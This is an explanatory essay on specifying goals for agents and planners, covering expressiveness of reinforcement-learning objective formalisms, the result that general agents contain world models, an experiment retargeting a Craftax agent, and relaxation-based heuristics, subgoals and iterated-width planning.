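Nebel's test allows a translation to rewrite the actions, whereas Subramani and colleagues keep the environment fixed. They compare 17 formalisms for specifying objectives in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They define an objective as a ranking of all policies in an environment, with ties allowed. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can.

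They use rankings rather than just the best policy because training often fails to find the best policy, and a ranking still gives a useful signal when that happens. Abel and his co-authors have a similar reason, which they illustrate with a grid containing a goal square and a fire. The task "reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but it doesn't specify that standing still is better than walking into the fire.

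Subramani et al. determined, for all 289 ordered pairs of the 17 formalisms, whether the first can express every policy ranking that the second can. They found that five formalisms can each express a ranking that none of the other four can. The table shows how these five score policies and gives one goal that each can't express.

| Formalism | Score of a policy | A goal it can't express |
|---|---|---|
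| Linear temporal logic | Probability that the history satisfies a formula | Rank three fixed routes from best to worst |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Prefer one first trip to another when all later trips are the same |
| Reward machine | Expected discounted reward, where rewards may depend on a finite memory of the history | Treat any chance of entering Las Vegas, however small, as equally bad |
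| Regularised reinforcement learning | Expected discounted reward minus a penalty that depends on how the policy spreads its choices over actions | Return by the same road |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | Any function of the expected discounted reward | Rank policies by their chance of returning by the same road |

The reward machine is limited because the score it gives a policy can change only slightly when the policy changes slightly. Suppose the van drives around forever and, on each lap, enters Las Vegas with a small probability ε. If ε is 0, it never goes there, but if ε is even one in a million, it is certain to go there eventually. The formula "always stay out of Las Vegas" therefore scores 1 for ε = 0 and 0 for every other ε. A reward machine can't match this, because a score that changes gradually and is the same for all positive values of ε must also be the same for 0.

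The penalty in regularised reinforcement learning depends only on the choice in the current state, so it can be added to a, b, c and d in the round-trip example and the contradiction remains. Outer nonlinear Markov rewards avoid that contradiction by applying a function to the expected total, but the function depends only on that total. Whatever the rewards are, either some policy that matches its roads at least half the time has the same expected total as one that never does, or some policy that matches them at most half the time has the same expected total as one that always does. The function has to give the two policies in that pair the same score.

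Their strengths vary just as much. LTL can distinguish policies that differ only early on, which limit averages can't, and its scores can jump, unlike those of reward machines. Limit averages can also jump, and they allow more than two grades. Reward machines have grades and a memory, and they take early events into account. Regularised reinforcement learning can reward randomness, so it can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. Outer nonlinear rewards can express a threshold, such as a delivery contract that requires at least a 50% chance of success and pays nothing extra for more.

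Even a program that scores whole histories can't express the threshold. If it gives successful deliveries a higher score than failed ones, a 90% chance of success has a higher expected score than a 60% chance, but the contract treats them alike. Subramani and his co-authors prove this for every function from histories to numbers, including those no program can compute.

It is debatable whether this counts against scoring programs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that preferences over chances of finitely many outcomes can be represented by the expected value of some score exactly when they satisfy four axioms of rationality. Someone who accepts the axioms can therefore argue that the threshold isn't a reasonable goal. Subramani and his co-authors leave open whether reasonable objectives can violate the axioms, though the contract is at least an ordinary one.

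The 17 formalisms for specifying goals are only partially ordered by what they can express. Even among the most expressive, neither formalism in some pairs can express everything the other can. Assigning a number to each policy can express preferences that depend on what the policy would do in states it never reaches, which some formalisms that compare lists of scores can't. But a list of scores can express "first minimise the risk, then among equal risks the cost", and no single number can represent every preference of that form. Only the formalism that writes out the complete ranking of policies can express every preference, and it does so by definition.

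The comparison covers only policies that choose actions based solely on the current state. Some of the results also rely on very permissive definitions. For example, outer multi-objective reinforcement learning, which applies a function to several expected totals, can express its full range of goals only with a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which is already 75 reward functions for five states and three actions.

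### The price of a richer language

A* needs only the best route to each city because the best route to Portland is the same wherever the journey goes next. With richer goals, the solver has to keep track of more than the van's city. With ten parcels, each aboard or in one of five cities, there are 5 × 6¹⁰, or about 302 million, states instead of five. If the goal is to visit ten particular places in any order, the solver has to track which ones the van has already visited, which gives 1,024 possibilities for each position of the van.

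If the goal is to return by the same road, two vans in Portland may need different roads home, so the solver has to treat them as being in different situations. An arbitrary scoring program may depend on every detail of the history, and then the solver cannot reuse work from one history on another. If three roads lead out of each city, there are about 3.5 billion ways to make 20 drives, and a solver that knows nothing about the program can only try whole histories and look at their scores. This is black-box search, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies.

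More expressive preconditions can also make planning harder. In Nebel's family of planning languages, if the planner doesn't know the whole state and preconditions may be any formula, an action is allowed only if its precondition holds in every state consistent with what the planner knows. Even deciding whether a one-step plan exists is then as hard as checking that a logical formula is true under every assignment of its variables. With 40 unknown facts, there are 1.1 trillion assignments, and nobody knows a method that is always much faster than going through them. In the languages without this combination, a computer can at least check a given plan quickly.

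Subramani and his co-authors suspect that none of the formalisms at the top of their order is practical to optimise in general, but they didn't measure the trade-off between expressiveness and difficulty for the 17 formalisms. A solver that accepts any scoring program can still end up like the program that tries every string of letters, which accepts an enormous range of goals but solves only a narrow range of them.

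### What a wide solved range requires

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must have learned about its environment if it achieves many multi-step goals.

In one goal language, a basic goal is to bring about one of a set of states (or state-action combinations) now, next or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of these subgoals in a fixed order, and a composite goal is met by completing any one of several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For example, "load parcel 1, then reach Portland, then reach Seattle, or go to Las Vegas" has depth 3. The language covers part of linear temporal logic (LTL) but leaves out "always" and "until".

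The number of goals grows very quickly with depth. With only two possible subgoals at each position, there are 1,024 sequences of length ten. A composite goal can combine any set of these sequences, so there are about 10³⁰⁸ goals.

An agent in this setting takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its failure rate is at most δ for goals up to depth n if, for each of these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. With δ = 0.1, it has to succeed at least 90% as often as the best policy would. The theorem says that one can then work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

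√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A set of estimates of these probabilities with a limited error is what the authors call a world model.

Suppose an attempt to drive from Portland to Seattle in the snow succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the van in Portland. Someone who doesn't know this probability gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can sound the horn and then make 20 attempts, of which at most k succeed, or flash the lights and then make 20 attempts, of which more than k succeed. The agent can't affect the snow, so it does best by choosing the likelier option with its first action. For k = 13, "more than k" is likelier, at 61%. For k = 14, "at most k" is likelier, at 58%. A perfect agent therefore switches from flashing the lights to sounding the horn between 13 and 14, and 14/20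 = 0.7 gives the probability. An agent that sometimes fails may switch a little too early or too late, and the bound limits how far off it can be.

The goals in the example have depth 41 because each attempt adds two subgoals (make the attempt, then get the specified result) and the first action adds one more. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound limits the error to 0.11 at depth 41 and 0.034 at depth 401. Even with δ = 0.9, the bound at depth 401 is only about 0.10. So an agent that falls far short of the best policy must still have learned a lot about its environment if it reaches long goals at all.

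The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which every state can be reached from every other and the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent observes the full state and makes no random choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions. For agents that choose at random, its bound requires δ below 1/2 and is somewhat weaker. In the snow example with δ = 0.1 and depth 401, the bound is about 0.049. The paper also shows that an agent needs to achieve only goals that combine two sequences. This makes the required set of goals considerably smaller, though it still grows exponentially with depth.

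Depth is essential, because Richens and his co-authors prove that agents that are optimal only for goals about the next state needn't contain any information about the probabilities. They also tested their method on agents that don't meet the assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This was a single small, artificial environment that lacks much of what makes real ones difficult.

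The result might apply directly to some agents, and Richens and his co-authors list several that follow LTL instructions they never met in training. But they note that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A table with the right action for every goal and history would be impossibly large, but it would meet the theorem's conditions as well as a planner does. Solving a wide range of goals is therefore evidence that the solver has knowledge, but it doesn't show how the solver uses it.

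### Changing goals without planning

*Searching for Goals*, a blog post inspired by Wentworth's idea of retargeting the search, describes an attempt to change the goals of a small trained agent. The agent, a neural network with about five million parameters, played Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which players gather resources, craft tools and fight monsters. It had trained for a billion steps, with rewards for increasingly difficult achievements.

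*Searching for Goals* first looked for a representation of the current goal inside the network. It used linear probes, simple models that here tried to predict the agent's next likely goal from the network's internal activity. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's raw observations, because the situation in the game usually makes it obvious what to do next. Using the probes' results to push the agent towards other goals didn't work either.

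The next attempt changed the agent's weights, the numbers that the network learns in training. The experimenter trained a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, for instance only for killing cows, then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough to make the original do as well as the copy on the new goal.

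The post interprets the agent as a set of reflexes for particular goals, although it looks like a retargetable solver. Different goals seemed to have their own sets of weights, with no common part that could take an arbitrary goal, but the post calls this evidence inconclusive. The new training may have only strengthened habits such as approaching a nearby cow, and the post found no sign of long-term reasoning that could be redirected. The agent also doesn't meet the definition of retargetable used here, since each new goal took another 50 million steps of training and a change to the solver itself.

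The post also mentions the opposite of the agent that could change goals without planning. Taufeeque, Bush and their colleagues studied the internal workings of an agent that plans far ahead by searching in two directions, but its environment offers no practical way to give it a different goal.

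## How a solver produces its own heuristics for a new problem

A user who gives a solver a new goal rarely supplies a heuristic with it. Wentworth treats this as a puzzle because efficient search needs heuristics, and heuristics are specialised. The straight-line distance to the goal helps someone plan a drive but not moderate an online debate. Yet Benito, his main example of a general problem-solver, did most of his jobs only once and still did them decently, so he can't have learned a new set of heuristics for each.

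Wentworth gives two explanations for how a solver gets heuristics for a new problem. First, general procedures for generating heuristics exist, so the solver can make new ones. The best understood is relaxation, which uses an easier version of the problem as a guide. Second, heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal, so a solver can often reuse the ones it has when only the goal changes.

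### Relaxing a sliding-tile puzzle

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles on a 3 × 3 board, with one cell left empty. The player slides neighbouring tiles into the empty cell until the tiles form a given arrangement. Prieditis (1993), in *Machine Discovery of Effective Admissible Heuristics*, describes such moves in the style of STRIPS, by their preconditions and effects. To slide tile t from cell x to cell y, the player needs three conditions to hold:

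- t is in x
- x is next to y
- y is empty

The move then adds the facts "t is in y" and "x is empty" and deletes the facts "t is in x" and "y is empty".

Pearl (1983), in *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics*, uses the position on the left as an example, with the arrangement on the right as the goal:

```
2 8 3        1 2 3
1 _ 4        8 _ 4
7 6 5        7 6 5
```

The shortest solution takes four moves: 8 down, 2 right, 1 up, 8 left. A solver that doesn't know this can estimate the number of moves by dropping conditions from the list and counting the moves needed to solve the easier puzzle.

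| Condition dropped | What a tile can now do | Moves to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Slide into the empty cell next to it | 4 |
| y is empty | Slide into any cell next to it, even on top of another tile | 4 |
| x is next to y | Jump into the empty cell from anywhere | 4 |
| Both | Jump into any cell | 3 |

Without the condition that y is empty, the tiles no longer block each other, so each one needs as many moves as there are rows and columns between it and its place. Tiles 1 and 2 need one move each and tile 8 needs two. The sum of these moves is called the Manhattan distance. If both conditions are removed, every tile outside its place needs exactly one move, so the estimate is the number of misplaced tiles.

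None of these estimates can be too high, because every solution of the real puzzle is also allowed in the easier one. They can be too low, though. For example, swapping 1 with 2 and 5 with 6 in the goal arrangement gives a Manhattan distance of 4. The first move must push a tile into the middle, further from its place, which raises the distance to 5, so the real solution takes at least 6 moves. Dropping more conditions allows more shortcuts, so the number of misplaced tiles is never higher than the Manhattan distance and usually guides A* less well.

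Pearl shows that such estimates are also consistent, meaning that a single step never lowers the estimate by more than the step costs:

h(n) ≤ c(n, n′) + h(n′)

Here c(n, n′) is the cost of the step from n to n′. The inequality holds because going through n′ is one way to reach the goal in the relaxed problem, and h(n) is the length of the best way. When the inequality holds, A* never needs to explore a state twice. Pearl observes that most heuristics people invent are consistent too, and he takes this as a sign that people find them by thinking about simplified versions of a problem. He supports this by challenging the reader to invent a natural heuristic that never overestimates but isn't consistent, not with an experiment.

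The same procedure works on the travelling salesman problem. The unfinished part of a round trip must connect the remaining cities, and two of its roads must meet at each one. Without the second requirement, the shortest network is a minimum spanning tree, which a computer finds quickly and whose length serves as an estimate. Without the first, the roads may form separate loops, and the result is another well-known estimate that is also quick to compute. According to Prieditis, mathematicians had known the problem since 1931, but nobody published the spanning-tree heuristic until about 1970. His program, Absolver II, searches for heuristics automatically by dropping preconditions or parts of the goal, or by replacing facts with a count of them. It rediscovered several known heuristics and found the first effective one of this kind for Rubik's Cube.

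### Ignoring what actions delete

A program can also keep all the preconditions and drop the deletions. Many domain-independent planners, which accept any problem written in a language like STRIPS, work this way. The deletions are a separate part of every action, so a planner can remove them without domain knowledge.

Suppose the delivery van is in Los Angeles, a parcel is in San Francisco, and the goal is to have the parcel in Portland and the van back in Los Angeles. The shortest plan has six actions: drive to San Francisco, load, drive to Portland, unload, and drive back in two stages. If actions never delete facts, a van that drives to San Francisco is there and also still in Los Angeles. The planner can therefore work in rounds, each time adding every fact that some action could make true.

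| Round | New facts |
|---|---|
| Start | Van in Los Angeles, parcel in San Francisco |
| 1 | Van in San Francisco, van in Las Vegas |
| 2 | Van in Portland, van in Seattle, parcel in the van |
| 3 | Parcel in Los Angeles, Las Vegas, Portland and Seattle |

After the third round, both parts of the goal hold. The planner then works backwards. Unloading the parcel in Portland required the van to be there with the parcel aboard, which required two drives and one loading. The relaxed plan therefore has four actions. It omits the two drives home because, in the relaxed problem, the van never stopped being in Los Angeles.

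The estimate is still useful for choosing the first drive. The relaxed plan has four actions left from San Francisco and five from Las Vegas, so the planner tries San Francisco first. It needs no information about roads or parcels beyond the list of actions.

The number of rounds can't exceed the number of facts, so checking whether a relaxed plan exists is quick. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard in general, so planners often accept a reasonably short one. This can make the estimate too high, and A* is then no longer guaranteed to find a shortest solution.

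### When a heuristic costs more than it saves

A relaxed problem isn't always easier to solve than the original. Pearl imagines an 8-puzzle in which tiles may also jump diagonally over each other, as in draughts. Solutions become shorter, but the solver has more moves to consider at every step.

Ignoring the empty cell has a similar effect if the solver treats the relaxed puzzle as a single search. A player can reach 181,440 positions from any position of the real puzzle, but the relaxed puzzle, where tiles may share cells, has 9⁸, or about 43 million. The Manhattan distance is quick to compute only because somebody noticed that the relaxed puzzle splits into eight separate puzzles, one for each tile, with nine positions each.

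Valtorta (1983), in *A Result on the Computational Complexity of Heuristic Estimates*, proved that without such a shortcut, computing a heuristic does not reduce the number of states explored. He compared Dijkstra's algorithm, a blind search that works like A* with h = 0, with A* using a heuristic computed by blind search of a relaxed problem. The relaxed problem has the same states but extra moves, and A* searches it separately for each state that needs a heuristic value. A* then explores every state that Dijkstra's algorithm does, whether in the original problem, the relaxed one, or both.

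The proof follows from what a blind search has to do to measure a distance. Let L be the length of the shortest solution, and let s be a state that Dijkstra's algorithm explores, so that its distance from the start is less than L. If A* computed an estimate for s itself, the blind search for that estimate began by exploring s. The other possibility is that A* never got as far as s, because it left some earlier state m on the shortest path to s unexplored. It did so because m looked too far from the goal, which gives

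d(start, m) + h(m) ≥ L > d(start, m) + d(m, s)

and therefore h(m) > d(m, s). But to find out that the goal is h(m) away from m, the blind search in the relaxed problem had to explore everything closer than that. Extra moves can only bring s closer to m, so the search explored s as well. For instance, if L is 10 and m is four moves from the start, A* can skip m only if h(m) is at least 6, and establishing this means exploring every state within five moves of m.

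Valtorta concedes that his measure treats a state in the relaxed problem as if it cost as much to explore as one in the original. In *A New Result on the Complexity*, Hansson, Mayer and Valtorta (1992) showed that it also doesn't help to guide the search of the relaxed problem with a heuristic from an even more relaxed one. A solver that computes Manhattan distances by a search guided by the number of misplaced tiles would do about as well to use that number directly on the original puzzle. The theorem does not apply to relaxed problems that can be simplified, for example by splitting them into independent parts. Mostow and Prieditis (1989), in *Discovering Admissible Search Heuristics by Abstracting and Optimizing*, built such simplification steps into the first Absolver program.

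In *Hierarchical A\**, Holte, Perez and colleagues extended Valtorta's theorem to simplified problems that merge states. For every state that a blind search must explore, A\* explores either the state itself or its counterpart in the simplified problem. This saves nothing if each state has its own counterpart, but when many states share one, exploring it can replace exploring all of them. On a 100 × 100 grid, a blind search from the bottom left corner to the bottom right explores at least 4,950 squares. A solver that first ignores the rows explores about 100 positions on a line to find every square's distance to the goal's column. It then searches straight along the bottom row, exploring about 200 positions and squares in total.

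Their experiments show that a heuristic produced this way may save little search once the work of computing it is counted. In the 5-puzzle, a smaller version of the 8-puzzle, blind search explored 348 states on average. A heuristic from a program that merged neighbouring states reduced this to 224, but computing the heuristic brought the total to 3,119, because the program explored the same merged states again and again. Reusing paths and distances from earlier searches cut the total to 560. Merging states into larger groups as well cut it to 340, just below blind search. With both changes, the program explored fewer states than blind search on all eight problem types they tried, but it saved roughly no computing time, at least in what they call a clumsy implementation.

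Absolver II had similar results. According to Holte and colleagues, its relaxations alone produced a heuristic that saved more work than it took to compute for two of 13 problems, and it succeeded on five others by adding steps that made the relaxed problem faster to solve.

The computation per problem also depends on how often a solver can reuse the result. If building a table of distances takes 10,000 explored states and the table saves 100 states per problem, the savings equal the work of building it after 100 problems. The distances that Holte and colleagues stored are valid for only one goal, so all 100 problems would need the same goal. Their program can keep the grouping of states when the goal changes, because the grouping doesn't depend on the goal.

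Some tables work for every goal. For Manhattan distances, a solver needs only the 81 distances between pairs of cells, whatever the goal arrangement. On a road map with two-way roads, a single blind search from Los Angeles gives a heuristic for trips between any two cities, because the road distance between cities A and B can't be less than the difference between their distances from Los Angeles. Las Vegas is 270 miles from Los Angeles and Seattle is 1,190, so the trip between them must be at least 920 miles. This is closer to the true distance of 1,123 miles than the airline estimate of 719. For San Francisco and Las Vegas, the bound is only 105 miles, although the real distance is 570. A solver with many goals on the same map can spread the work of building the table over all of them.

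### Heuristics from earlier problems

Relaxation requires a list of the problem's conditions, which Benito didn't have for most of his jobs. Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980) describes how heuristics can come from experience instead. For Lenat, a heuristic is knowledge that suggests promising actions, or warns against bad ones, in a certain kind of situation. It records what would have saved time on earlier problems, and it helps later because actions that suit one situation usually suit similar ones.

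Lenat's program AM looked for interesting concepts in mathematics. It started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and 243 heuristic rules. From these it defined the natural numbers and prime numbers, and conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. It then got stuck in number theory because its rules were still about sets, and it defined useless concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even. When Lenat's team added some concepts from plane geometry, the same thing soon happened there. AM could use its heuristics to make new concepts but not new heuristics, and Lenat concluded that a solver moving into a new field needs new heuristics as well as new concepts.

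Lenat proposes three ways to derive new heuristics from existing ones or from past results. The first is to specialise a rule, for example by turning "generalise a condition" into "generalise a condition by removing one of its parts". The narrower rule is stronger, but it works only for conditions made of several parts. Applying it to the three conditions for sliding a tile is relaxation. The second is to generalise from cases, where successes lead to rules that propose actions and failures lead to rules that exclude them. Failures are more common, which Lenat thinks is why most search programs use heuristics mainly to exclude options. The third is to reason by analogy, adapting the rules for one concept to another that was discovered in the same way.

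Specialising heuristics was less productive than Lenat had hoped. When he, Herbert Simon and Woody Bledsoe arranged AM's rules from general to specific, the tree had 12 levels. They could reduce it to four levels and fewer than 50 rules without losing anything, because most of the specific rules were no better than the general ones above them. For example, "smack a malfunctioning device" works as well as "smack a malfunctioning projector", unless someone knows where that projector's motor is. This result comes from one program's rules, and Lenat thinks comparing heuristics in other ways, such as by speed, might give a deeper tree.

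### Do heuristics carry over to new goals?

AM ran into trouble when it moved to a new subject, whereas Wentworth's second explanation concerns new goals in a familiar environment, where he expects heuristics to carry over. For example, looking for a free slot first helps someone with a tight calendar plan a meeting, a workout or a holiday, and straight-line distance helps with most road trips. One possible reason is that an environment has stable constraints, such as time, money and the speed of travel, and the same few tend to be the tightest for very different goals. Another is that distant parts of the world affect each other mostly through a few summary quantities, so improving those quantities is useful for many goals.

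The examples all use one type of goal, though. Leon Lang, summarising the argument in a comment on Wentworth's post, limited it to goals of similar types, such as "reach city X" or "do X this week". Suppose a tyre company wants the longest possible test drive from Los Angeles to Seattle that visits no city twice. The map and destination are the same, but airline distance is now misleading. The search has to keep the options that might still turn out long, so its estimates must never be too low, and airline distances are always too low. From Portland, after a stop in San Francisco, the estimate is 129 miles, but the van can still drive 2,143 miles by way of Las Vegas.

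A solver that can relax problems can still produce a heuristic here. It can drop the requirement that the remaining roads join up into one trip and add up the longest road out of each city that the van still has to leave. From Portland this gives 1,020 + 1,123 = 2,143 miles, which happens to be exactly right. So a stock of heuristics that fits the environment covers many goals of a familiar type, but a solver needs a way to generate new ones when the type changes.

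Rohin Shah, who had argued that trained systems don't have enough compute to compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, questioned whether training would produce either of these. In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he imagined a trained AI system that works like one big A* search with a single built-in goal. Training improves the system in small steps, and the search only ever serves that one goal, so he asked why training wouldn't fill it with heuristics that are specific to the goal and therefore faster. Replacing the goal would then leave the system with the wrong heuristics.

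Wentworth replied that he expects a different design, in which the rest of the system repeatedly calls on the search to solve new subproblems. Even a system with one overall goal would then give its search many different goals, and the search would either generate its own heuristics or draw on a common stock of general ones. Shah agreed that a trained system could have this structure and that his objection didn't clearly apply to it. He still expected real systems to be much more tuned to their training problems, with search in a minor role.

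Their disagreement is partly about how varied the subproblems are. If a system uses its search only to find routes, heuristics for routes are enough, and training does not favor a general way of making heuristics. The Craftax agent appears to have separate weights for each goal, which fits Shah's expectation better, but the evidence from that one small network was inconclusive.

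## Breaking a problem into subgoals and searching for each

In his answer to Shah, Wentworth assumed a search that the rest of a system calls many times on smaller problems. *Searching for Search* similarly argues that even a system trained toward only one target gains from a retargetable search if it breaks its problem into parts, because each part has its own target.

The solver picks a subgoal, searches for a plan from the start to the subgoal, and then searches for a plan from there to the original goal. It can split either half the same way. This works only if the search accepts the subgoal as a goal. The table for a single maze has only one goal, so it can't be used to find a junction halfway. A route finder whose goals all have the form "be at junction X" can use Portland as a midpoint on the way to Seattle, but it can't use "have the parcel aboard". The second search often has to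 preserve what the first one achieved, as in "be in Seattle with the parcel still aboard", so the goal language usually needs conjunctions.

### How much a midpoint saves

Suppose ten actions are possible in every state, the shortest plan has 12 steps, and no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. At a depth of 12 steps, a blind search meets 10¹² states, which takes about 11.6 days at a million states per second. If the solver knows a state halfway along the plan, it needs only two searches of six steps each:

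10⁶ + 10⁶ = 2 × 10⁶

Searching both halves takes two seconds if the solver knows the midpoint, but usually it has to guess. With 100 candidate midpoints, one of them right, it searches at most 100 × 2 × 10⁶ = 2 × 10⁸ states, which takes 200 seconds. With 500,000 candidates, the total is 10¹² states, the same as searching without a midpoint.

The position of a subgoal also affects how much search remains. A known subgoal only two steps from the start still leaves a ten-step search, or 10¹⁰ states. Three known, evenly spaced subgoals leave four three-step searches, or 4,000 states in total.

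A solver can also reduce the search to about 2 × 10⁶ states without a subgoal, by searching forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. This requires a goal made up of one or a few particular states, and actions the solver can trace backwards. It halves the search depth only once, whereas each additional subgoal shortens the searches again.

### Subgoals that undo one another

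The arithmetic assumes that the second search can leave the result of the first alone. The standard counterexample is the Sussman anomaly, which has three toy blocks on a table:

```
Start        Goal

               A
C              B
A   B          C
```

A player moves one block at a time, and only if nothing lies on top of it, either to the table or onto another uncovered block. The goal consists of two facts, "A is on B" and "B is on C". The shortest plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. A solver that takes the two facts one at a time, by the shortest route to each, needs more:

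- If it starts with "A is on B", it moves C to the table and A onto B. It then has to take A off to put B onto C, and put A back afterwards, which makes five moves.
- If it starts with "B is on C", it puts B onto C at once, and A is now underneath both. To reach "A is on B", it moves B and C to the table and A onto B. This undoes "B is on C", and repairing that takes three more moves, which makes seven.

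Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, attributes the difficulty to the choice of subgoals rather than to the blocks. Adding "C is on the table" as the first subgoal lets the solver build the tower from the bottom up without undoing anything. The user didn't state this subgoal, and it's true in the goal state only because every tower has to stand on something.

Korf calls a set of subgoals serializable if there is an order in which the solver never needs to undo one it has already achieved. In the blocks example, the order "B is on C", then "A is on B" works if the solver moves C to the table first and fails if it puts B straight onto C. The tutorial slides *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* define a stricter condition. Two subgoals are trivially serializable for a planner if it can extend every partial plan for either one into a plan for both. A planner that can add moves only at the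 end of a plan can't extend "B onto C" this way, but one that can also insert moves at the beginning can put "C to the table" before it and "A onto B" after it. More flexible plans take more computation to handle, so the slides recommend the planner with the least flexible plans for which most problems are still trivially serializable.

On Rubik's Cube, the natural subgoals are to put the small cubes in place one by one. Every published method Korf knew of moves some of them out of place again, at least temporarily, to position the others. He concedes that one sequence of subgoals would always work, which is to repeatedly get one move closer to the goal. But checking whether a state meets such a subgoal requires a brute-force search or a table of all states, and a subgoal is useful only if the solver can recognise it with little computation.

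### Problems that give no sign of progress

If subgoals fail, a heuristic may still show whether the solver is getting closer. Korf tested this on the 2 × 2 × 2 version of the cube, which has 3,674,160 states, few enough for a computer to find the exact distance from each one to the goal. The average distance is 8.76 moves and the greatest is 11. He then tried four estimates of progress:

- the number of small cubes in the right place and orientation
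- a score that counts place and orientation separately
- the number of neighbouring pairs that are right relative to each other
- the sum of the moves each small cube would need on its own

For almost every value of every estimate, the average true distance was within 10% of 8.76 moves. No value corresponded to a group of states that was even one move closer to the goal than average. The states that looked closest to the goal were further away than average.

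Korf concluded that any useful heuristic for Rubik's Cube would probably be quite complex, but his only evidence was that the best four he could think of had not been useful. Absolver II later found an effective heuristic for the full cube by relaxing the problem. So when one solver's heuristics show no progress on a problem, a solver that measures something else may still detect it.

Some problems give no sign that a subgoal has been reached. A lock with twelve dials of ten digits each has 10¹² combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 120 tries. If the lock only opens or stays shut, the thief can't tell when the first six digits are right, so that subgoal can't guide the search, which becomes the black-box search of the no-free-lunch theorem.

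### Problem width

In 2012, Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, proposed a number that indicates how hard a planning problem is. They call it width. It measures how many facts a solver has to keep track of at the same time. The width of a problem is the smallest number w for which there is a chain of fact combinations, each with at most w facts, such that

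- the first combination is true at the start
- every shortest plan for one combination becomes a shortest plan for the next if the solver adds one suitable action
- every shortest plan for the last combination is also a shortest plan for the goal

If the goal is already true, the width is 0.

Suppose the delivery van is in Los Angeles, a parcel is in San Francisco, and the goal is "the parcel is in Portland". The following chain works:

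1. the van is in Los Angeles
2. the van is in San Francisco
3. the parcel is aboard
4. the van is in Portland and the parcel is aboard
5. the parcel is in Portland

The first link is true at the start, and each later link takes one more action than the one before. The fourth link needs two facts, so the width is at most 2. It can't be 1, because the shortest plan for the single fact "the van is in Portland" leaves the parcel behind.

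Lipovetzky and Geffner's algorithm, iterated width (IW), doesn't require anyone to find the chain in advance. It runs a series of blind searches, IW(0), IW(1), IW(2) and so on, until one reaches the goal. Each is a breadth-first search, which explores all states one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on. IW(i) keeps a new state only if it makes some combination of at most i facts true for the first time in the search.

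In the van example, IW(1) reaches a state with the parcel aboard in San Francisco. The van then drives to Portland, but it has already been there without the parcel, so no single fact is new and IW(1) discards the state. IW(2) keeps it because the pair "van in Portland, parcel aboard" is new. Unloading the parcel then completes the plan.

IW(i) keeps at most as many states as there are combinations of up to i facts, a number that grows roughly as nⁱ for n facts. With ten parcels and five cities, there are 65 facts, five for the van's location and six for each parcel's. IW(2) keeps at most 65 + (65 × 64)/2 = 2,145 of the about 302 million states. Lipovetzky and Geffner proved that IW(w) finds a shortest plan for any problem of width w. The full IW procedure may return a longer plan because a search with a smaller i sometimes succeeds first.

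A problem's width depends on its description. If every complete state counted as a single fact, every problem would have a width of at most 1, but there would be as many facts as states, so the bound would be useless.

To see how common low widths are, Lipovetzky and Geffner took standard problems from 37 planning domains and split each problem with N goal facts into N problems with one goal fact each. This gave 37,921 problems. They allowed each solver two hours and two gigabytes of memory.

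| Solver | Single-goal problems solved, out of 37,921 |
|---|---|
| Greedy search with a heuristic that adds up relaxed costs | 34,849 |
| IW | 34,627 |
| Blind depth-first search with a growing depth limit | 9,010 |
| Blind breadth-first search | 8,762 |

IW solved 91% of the problems without a heuristic, using the goal only as a stopping condition. But 21,859 of the problems come from one easy domain, Visitall, where IW(1) solved them all. Excluding Visitall, IW solved 12,768 of 16,062, about 79%. Averaged over the domains, IW(1) solved 37% of the problems and IW(2) another 51%. In OpenStacks, neither solved any.

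Lipovetzky and Geffner proved that the width is at most 2 in the blocks world, in a parcel-delivery domain and in sliding-tile puzzles of any size when the goal is a single fact. Bonet and Geffner explain such results in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* using general policies, which are rules that work for every problem in a domain. For parcel delivery, one such policy is "drive to the parcel, load it, drive to its destination, unload it". A domain has bounded width if it has a general policy that always finds shortest plans and can be represented with small combinations of facts.

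Most real planning problems have several goal facts, which together can have a large width. With ten parcels to deliver, the chain would have to record which ones have arrived. Serialized iterated width, or SIW, therefore runs IW until it reaches a state with one more goal fact than before, keeps that state, and starts IW again from there. Ten parcels then require ten searches of at most 2,145 states each.

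Before SIW accepts a state, it checks whether the remaining goals can still be reached without undoing those already achieved, using a relaxed problem in which actions delete nothing. In the Sussman anomaly, this check rejects moving B onto C first, because A is then beneath C, which can't be moved without taking B off it. IW(1) finds no other acceptable state. IW(2) accepts the state with C on the table and B on C, and one more move then solves the problem.

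On 1,150 problems with their original goals, SIW solved 819, and greedy search with the heuristic solved 789. SIW's plans were much shorter, averaging 44 actions compared with 137. But splitting a goal into single facts isn't always enough. In peg solitaire, IW(1) solved 92% of the single-goal problems, yet SIW solved only six of the 30 complete puzzles, while the greedy search solved all 30. SIW probably struggles because every jump removes a peg for good and it never backtracks from a state it has kept, so it can use up pegs that it needs later. In the Floortile domain, IW(1) solved 96% of the single-goal problems, but SIW solved none of the 20 full problems. Splitting works if each goal fact has a low width and the solver can reach the facts in some order without hitting a dead end.

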